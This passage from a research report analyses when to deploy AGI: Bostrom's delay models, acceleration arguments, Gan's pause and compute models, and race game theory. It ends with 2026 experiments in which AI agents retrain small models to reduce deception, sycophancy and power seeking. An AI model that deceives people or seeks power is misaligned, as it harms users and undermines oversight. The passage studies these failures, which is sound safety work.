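| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the 10 percent row, someone who starts at a 50 percent risk waits more than nine years and then accepts an almost one in five chance that everyone dies. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it is very slow, because many of the people waiting would die before the risk fell much.

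With McAleese's estimates, the best choice in this model is instead to launch at once. At a 50 percent risk, the 2.5 percent of people who die during a year's delay each lose a 50 percent chance of a very long life. This lowers the average chance of a very long life by about 1.2 percentage points, more than the one point that alignment work adds.

Other assumptions about people's preferences shift the dates without removing this pattern. In one variation, Bostrom values each future year 3 percent less than the one before, which shrinks the benefit of living for centuries. This discount raises the best wait from zero to 29 years for someone facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favors earlier dates, because old and sick people cannot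 wait long and have less to lose.

### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate, so Bostrom also divides the wait into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems, which may work differently. Once developers have built AGI but not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

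In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years before AGI. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the next year, before returning to 5 percent. Someone who starts at a 50 percent risk faces a 39 percent risk when AGI arrives. They do best to pause then for 1.3 years, until both fast stages are over and the risk is about 20 percent. Someone who starts at a 20 percent risk does best to pause for about nine months.

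Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the years before AGI as well. In the same scenario, people who start at 20 or 50 percent should skip all five of those years and then pause for 1.3 years, because a month of safety work achieves much more once the real system exists. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The stage lengths and rates are his own illustrations, and the strategy depends on whether the expected burst of safety progress occurs.

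Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the system is and learns from repeated, imperfect safety tests. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify launching sooner. In both scenarios, testing works better than a fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

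Pausing late has its own dangers. Although undeployed AGI adds no risk in the staged model, Bostrom recognizes that AI just short of full AGI might spread bioweapons or provoke a war. He finds that doubling the death rate generally shortens the best pause. He also warns that pausing too early could leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more.

### How much depends on future generations

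The sharpest criticism concerns the people Bostrom leaves out. In an online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that even living people want things that a count of healthy life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Habryka, one of the forecasters in Lifland's poll, argued that the choice of view determines the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, Habryka argued, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

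Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex morality, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that concern for one's children favors a later date, while concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. He also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He had planned a companion analysis of how to minimize existential risk but set it aside, so the paper does not directly answer the objection.

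The formula can supply a rough one. If only humanity's survival matters, the background risk b takes the place of the death rate and m₁ drops out, so the launch threshold becomes

P* = b / (b + λ).

Ord's odds for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics imply a b of about 0.04 percent a year. If AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is then about 0.4 percent instead of 19 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait grows from eight months to about 38 years. Even with b at 0.3 percent, the best wait is about 19 years. The critics are therefore right that the result depends on leaving out future generations.

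The two halves of Bostrom's advice depend on it to different degrees. Pausing once AGI exists still makes sense if safety progress is fastest then, but rushing to reach AGI mostly does not. If another year of work before AGI removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, it is worth the delay unless the risk at launch would already be below about 0.8 percent. Someone who gives future people some weight, but less than equal weight, would choose a wait between the two extremes.

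The person-affecting view can also support delay. One commenter noted that multi-year pauses are optimal under many of Bostrom's assumptions. In reply to another commenter, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He wrote that the view would probably favor a much slower and more cautious pace if people were individually and collectively safe.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

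Trammell and Aschenbrenner do care about the long-term future, and they still argue that faster technological progress is usually safer, because it shortens the time spent in danger. Suppose the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard over all future time is then

∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed at every level halves the total.

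If the hazard does not fall toward zero quickly enough, the total hazard over time is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain, so acceleration cannot make survival less likely. If it does fall quickly enough, the total is finite and acceleration reduces it. Stopping progress forever guarantees disaster, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

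This gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn to the idea that safety is a luxury. In their second model, a planner gives up some consumption to reduce danger. Consumption is A × x, where x is the share of its potential that society chooses to consume, and the hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

with β larger than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and society halves x, people consume as much as before, but the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half its former level. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development.

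*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites some evidence for this mechanism, namely the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. The strength of the effect depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called θ. In a related model of AI-driven growth, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with θ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. With θ at 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and faster growth raises the tolerance further.

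Wealth may not make governments cautious, though. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early version of the argument, one participant pointed out that fear of conquest can push a country to build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

Some advocates of faster AI have cited the result. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* presents it as a reason faster development may be safer. But AI fits the assumptions poorly, because the basic argument covers only state hazard, and much of the concern about AI is over step hazard, which speed alone doesn't reduce.

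Acceleration can increase risk if running many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, for example because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. In that case, according to a passage from a newer version of the paper reproduced in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version adds that the safest speed "may easily be high." This is an argument against stopping forever, but it does not show that AI's present speed is below the safest one, so slowing down could still be safer.

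The result also fails if protective policies and tools don't speed up when technology does. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that represents policies and tools improving at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. A race to build more capable models resembles this case if alignment research and regulation don't advance as quickly.

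Finally, the wealth effect takes time, because governments have to notice that they are richer, decide to spend more on safety and then get results. If AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best experts in 18 months, as the AI Futures Project expects if development proceeds at full speed, most of the danger could pass before any of that happens. The argument is stronger for technology in general over many decades than for rapid development by AI companies.

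### Safety knowledge that carries over

Gan models that sprint directly. A laboratory, which stands for the whole frontier, divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. Capability F starts at 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, and reaches 1 when AI dominates top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the monthly rate

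dS/dt = σ × y(s).

Here σ is safety productivity at the lab's usual level of effort, and y is a multiplier that rises with s, the share of computing power that goes to safety. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S),

where the bracket adds state hazard to step hazard and the last factor scales both down. Each time S grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard halves for the current model and every later one.

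In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, which cuts the time needed to halve the hazard from about eight months to 2.9. The gain is limited because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress comes from watching the lab's deployed models, which needs no computing power of its own, and that computing power has diminishing returns for the other half.

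At full speed, the scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Since the probability is 1 − exp(−H), the cumulative hazard H is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the lab stops before the sprint and works only on safety for about six months, long enough to halve the hazard twice. If it then follows its original path, the cumulative hazard is a quarter of ln 4, or 0.35, and the chance of catastrophe is about 29 percent. Including the danger during the pause would add less than one percentage point, because the first model is still fairly harmless.

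The example also shows that halving the hazard does not halve the probability. The first halving lowers the risk from 75 percent to 50, and the second lowers it to 29. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent risk of an AI takeover by 2100. Halving the hazard twice would lower that risk to about 7 percent.

### The value of a month's pause

A month of pause gains knowledge that protects everything afterward and costs a month of exposure to the current model. If the lab later resumes the same path, Gan shows that the reduction in cumulative hazard from a short pause, per month, is

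m × H′ − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, H′ is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the scenario, with the usual safety effort, this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The first month of pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

Pausing is worth less later in the scenario. Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, so three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the path remains, that a pause at the usual safety share adds more risk than it removes.

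This appears to contradict Bostrom's preference for a late pause. Gan tests the disagreement by modeling a 12-month pause in which the lab moves computing power from capability research to safety. If safety productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value, an immediate pause is best and leaves a 15 percent risk. An immediate pause is still best if productivity triples along the way. Starting late, at about month nine, is best only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for stronger models. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

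The two models also differ on what happens during the pause. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, an undeployed AGI is harmless, while Gan's late pause leaves a powerful AI system running. A late pause therefore looks better if developers can securely contain the finished system while they study it. If they can't, the case for pausing early is stronger.

### Limiting both danger and delay

Gan also uses figures from an AI Futures Project proposal for regulating AI labs to ask whether a regulator could promise to cap the monthly hazard without letting the country fall behind a rival. The scenario allows a delay of 12 months beyond the 18 months needed at full speed. The cap is 0.0492 a month, which is just under a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

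Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the reduction takes about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction takes more than 30 months, and no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

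A workable plan also has to leave some computing power for building the next models. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. The total supply of computing power quadruples during that year, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the supply instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The lab can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

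As a result, customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years, however, they lose only 13 percent of the value, because in the model most of it comes in the later years, when AI is better and computing power more plentiful. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would still be 8 percent.

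The cap guarantees much less than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The risk in Gan's plan is low because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period and reaches it only at the end.

### Safety productivity as the deciding unknown

Gan's inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project judged that a sprint at full speed would carry a 75 percent risk and that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut it to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety effort, and calculates that a month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard for the risk to fall that far. The model therefore cannot be evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, because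 Gan set the productivity of research to produce that drop.

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive, the same pause leaves a risk of about 57 percent, and if it is twice as productive, about 17 percent. If research achieves nothing, the risk rises slightly to 76 percent, because the pause only adds exposure.

Some ways of slowing down do worse than that when research achieves nothing. Gan finds that limiting the share of computing power used for capability research so that the sprint ends a year later raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs do their research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when running the models is most dangerous. An early pause could still lower the risk by 4.7 points if computing power kept growing in the meantime,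 because the lab would then pass through the dangerous levels faster. But that benefit assumes that a given gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which people who worry about an overhang dispute.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, argues that whether slowing down lowers the risk depends on the hazards and on safety productivity, not on anyone's preferences. Preferences affect how much risk to accept in return for earlier benefits, which is mainly what Bostrom and his critics disagree about. Two people with the same values could still disagree about a pause because one expects alignment research to halve the danger every few months and the other expects that to take years.

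Gan's plan of learning first also depends on how long knowledge stays useful, since methods developed on the earliest model must keep protecting much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan can achieve both of its promised results only if research is more productive than the 8.3 percent a month that Gan assumes. A regulator would therefore need evidence on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger and how well the results carry over to the next generation of models.

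## Game theory of competing developers and states

A single planner can wait until research has made the transition safe enough, but a developer with rivals doesn't control the date and may give up safety to avoid losing. Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Applying this method to AI shows how the danger depends on the number of competitors, the distance between them and what they know about one another. All of these can change during a delay, so they help determine w, the yearly rise in risk from worsening conditions.

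Most of these models assume that precautions slow a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious rival.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a simple model that many later works extend or dispute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

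A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005 because the AI would avoid disaster half the time. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by 0.01 in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

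At a safety level of 0.8, a team making the same cut would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005, so both teams would keep cutting until they reached 0.5. Each would then have a 25 percent chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50 percent if both could bind themselves to complete safety.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that one leads by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by dropping below s − ∆, so winning is worth at most s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to challenge as long as s is no more than ∆/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level. The risk of disaster is

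1 − ∆/e

when the lead is smaller than e, and zero when it is larger. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent risk and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent risk. The average lead between two randomly drawn teams is one third, so the average risk is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams know nothing.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster, in percent, with µ = 1.

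| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

More enmity raises the risk throughout the table. More teams also raise it, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

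Ignorance is safest in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces part of this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck also affects who wins, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. They also find more danger when a losing team's AI can cause a disaster too, because trailing teams take the fewest precautions and each team relies on the others to be careful. The case for keeping progress secret is therefore weak unless the race is very close and very decisive.

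*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind with human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, which fits the prediction that weaker teams take less care. A laboratory game can't reproduce the real stakes, but the result suggests that how carefully a developer works may depend on its position in the race as well as on the size of the danger.

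### More firms, and richer ones

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Someone comparing early and late arrivals in this model could see risk falling with time, but the cause would be the number of firms, not the extra years.

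The model also has a critical number of firms, below which achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. Once there are more firms than that, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda, one of the economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for example, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −500 to every firm, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. If a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out of the race is worth −100, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 40 − 100 = −60. The firm would join even if its entry raised the risk to 27 percent.

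Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers have room to spend on safety as well as capability, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A delay during which investment and chips accumulate could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many developers share them. For the same reason, restricting computing power doesn't always improve safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

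In the same model, credible promises to go slowly help because rivals slow down in response, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. This result does not hold in general. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adds rivals to the model of an 18-month sprint and finds that their response depends on the size of the prize. When labs are roughly level, a small act of restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning it, where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, the others speed up. The threshold is three times what a lab keeps without winning when there are three labs, and 15 times when there are five.

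Gan also calculates how much safety a month must buy before a racing lab will accept the delay. It must lower cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. If a common rule set the pace for all of them, a month would be worth taking at 0.25 percent.

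| Who sets the pace | Months to finish the sprint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The three-lab row is taken as an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the other rows are calculated from it. Each lab keeps its own computing power when another joins, and the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from labs choosing to go faster. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

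Removing one of three labs helps almost as much as a common rule with a 12-month limit. The rule helps far more without that limit, but it then leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research and assumes that no foreign rival overtakes the labs in the meantime. A government that could not bind foreign developers should expect much less from the unlimited rule.

Competition can slow AI as well as speed it up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience with its own. This incentive to wait applies more to releasing a system, when others' failures are visible, than to developing one in private.

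### When a firm will stop

In the models so far, firms choose how fast or how carefully to go. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms instead choose how far to push a dangerous technology before they stop. Both advance at the same speed, and stopping is permanent. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the risk is pure step hazard and ends when both firms have stopped.

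The race ends if each firm immediately sees when the other stops. A firm keeps advancing as long as another step would, if its rival stood still, raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster the step adds. Once the gain is no longer larger, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. The frontier never passes this point, but it always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

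Even with perfect monitoring, the point can be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4, while better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop after

ln(0.3 / 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 1.0

units of time, with a 22 percent chance of disaster along the way. If a technical lead also wins market share, the incentive to advance rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The firms may then continue for 3.5 units, with a 78 percent chance of disaster.

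Slow detection makes the race more dangerous. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. If it is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

Trust can matter even more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop racing. In the paper's numerical example, news that one firm has stopped takes two units of time on average to reach the other. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster if firms see less than about a 9 percent chance that their rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and never stopping are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to keep racing,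 so two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. These thresholds are low because continuing the race in this example leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, so firms have little to lose by stopping.

Better monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm a reason to keep racing until it has proof its rival has stopped, which can prevent the two from stopping together. With trust at 8 percent in the same example, a joint stop is possible if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time, fails if detection takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, and stopping becomes possible again below 0.6. A modest improvement in verification could therefore do harm where trust is very low, while a large one would help.

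### When safety research keeps moving

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and resume development. They also add safety progress, modeled as a threshold that rises at a fixed rate g, measured as a share of the fastest possible pace of development. Capabilities below the threshold are harmless. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, even during a pause, so the danger is a state hazard, unlike the step hazard in *Racing to Ruin*.

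A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium of the kind studied. If λ is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing isn't an equilibrium of that kind. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

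With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half the top speed of development, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90 percent of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. A hazard of 0.3 is too low to support pacing in the first case but high enough to rule out all-out racing in the second. Alignment research can thus lower w as well as raise s, and an analyst who estimates the two separately will miss this benefit.

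Whether firms pause also depends on how far capabilities are above the threshold at the start. Evenly matched firms will pause until safety catches up if capabilities are only slightly above it, but they race on if capabilities are far above it, because a pause would then sacrifice too much growth and involve too much exposure. A slowdown that firms would keep to voluntarily is therefore easier to begin early. Hidden internal models make such a slowdown harder, because a firm can build a longer lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing continues only if the gap between internal development and public deployment is short enough.

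### What a delay does to the race

These models show what would make the risk rise or fall over time, though none of them gives a single curve. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the risk is 1 − ∆/e, where ∆ is the leader's lead and e is how bad it is to lose. If the leader starts 0.5 ahead and e is 1, the risk is 50 percent. A delay that halves the lead raises the risk to 75 percent. If the delay also produces an agreement that halves e, the risk returns to 50 percent.

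The effects of new competitors and safety progress can be compared in the same way. Going from two teams to three raises the average risk from 67 to 75 percent. In the model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, and research that reduced this penalty by a quarter would bring the risk back to about 67 percent. If research reduced the penalty by 5 percent each year, that would take between five and six years. A delay of that length would leave the risk roughly unchanged if one team joined in the meantime, and would lower it if none did. These numbers depend on arbitrary units, but the comparison shows that it is useful to measure how fast the penalty for safety is shrinking and how fast the field is growing. The actual number of frontier developers and the size of the American lead over China have to come from the public record.

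Delay can also end the chance of a bargain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the 2013 model to agreements in which the winner shares its profits. Before a clear leader emerges, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, examines deals in which states trade technology for restraint, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laggard gives up the most dangerous work, and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind cannot credibly threaten to resume racing. So a delay that narrows a very wide lead may make a bargain possible, even though it would raise the risk if no bargain followed.

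Theft could raise or lower the risk. If a rival steals the leading AI system, the lead shrinks, and in the 2013 model a fall in the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the risk from 50 to 90 percent. But a leader that expects its discoveries to spread gains less from making them quickly. Gan finds that labs that publish every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace a common rule would set, since none could get ahead. Real thefts are partial and come late, so they probably narrow the lead without removing the incentive to race.

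Most of the models also leave out shared safety research, treating safety either as a sacrifice each developer makes alone or as something that improves at a rate developers don't affect. Rivals who publish alignment methods could make precautions easier for everyone, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make such cooperation between the United States and China much harder. If so, rivalry would slow safety progress as well as adding to the danger directly.

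The models do include rivals who fear the same catastrophe, but they differ on how much that fear helps. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that shared fear alone won't stop a race. If a catastrophe threatens both sides whoever wins, it lowers the value of racing and of holding back equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, like the loss of 100 in the two-firm example. Tan proposes liability rules that make developers bear more of the cost. In *Racing to Ruin*, shared fear does end the race, because one firm's stopping causes the other to stop. The effect of shared fear therefore depends on whether restraint by one side changes what the other does, which depends more on verification and trust than on how frightened either side is.

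These models mostly treat the hazard as known, but accidents or research during a delay could change people's estimates of it. In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh note that it can make them stop later if the danger persists after they stop. With a discount rate of 5 percent and an existing hazard of 5 percent a year, a firm would need 10 percent more profit to accept one more percentage point of hazard. If the existing hazard were 15 percent, it would need only 5 percent more, because it would have less expected future profit to lose.

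## Experiments on how fast alignment research is progressing

In Gan's models, the value of a pause depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. No experiment measures that directly, but experimenters can measure how quickly researchers reduce one kind of bad behavior in one model. In 2026, several teams gave this research to AI agents. Agents suit such experiments because a team can repeat the same search many times and knows how long each run took and what it cost.

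### Failures that have a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception (stating something the model privately knows to be false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They asked AI agents to retrain small open models, with about two to seven billion parameters, to fail less often.

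For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score so the other four could build on it. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

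The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rises from 60 to 90 percent on a test has closed 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. That mean drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, but the amount varied widely. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that they closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report only 23 and 29 percent for their full setup. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The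 gains also mostly held in Petri, a tool that simulates longer adversarial conversations. When agents optimized for a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize.

The comparison with human researchers gave the agents an advantage. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and the comparison used the best. For three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities, a problem that a second attempt might fix.

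In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, human guidance about where to start added little, and most of the progress came from fast trial and error. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding chips, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so one of them would cost more than that for a single eight-hour day.

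Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* had earlier found a similar advantage on a problem closer to the long-term worry, that people may one day have to supervise AI whose knowledge exceeds their own. Agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The experimenters could compute this score because they had the correct answers and withheld them, but nobody would have such answers for an AI whose knowledge exceeded any person's.

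Chen and colleagues also had a current model try to align its successor, an approach that AI companies may come to rely on. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet was optimizing for, so it probably overstates the general improvement.

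The successor was also only slightly more capable than its teacher. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, the teacher, Sonnet 5, scores 156 and the successor, Opus 4.8, scores 158. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven weeks of progress. The experiment supports handing alignment down through a series of small steps in capability, but it didn't test a large jump.

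These scores are hard to convert into safety productivity. If danger fell in proportion to failures on the deception tests, closing 85 percent of the gap would halve the danger 2.7 times in two days, whereas Gan assumes that one halving takes about eight months at the usual level of effort. The experiment doesn't refute Gan's assumption, because small models that lie on a test were never the main source of danger. It does show that researchers can now reduce some known failures very quickly once they have a good test. How much that lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on how much of the danger comes from failures of that kind.

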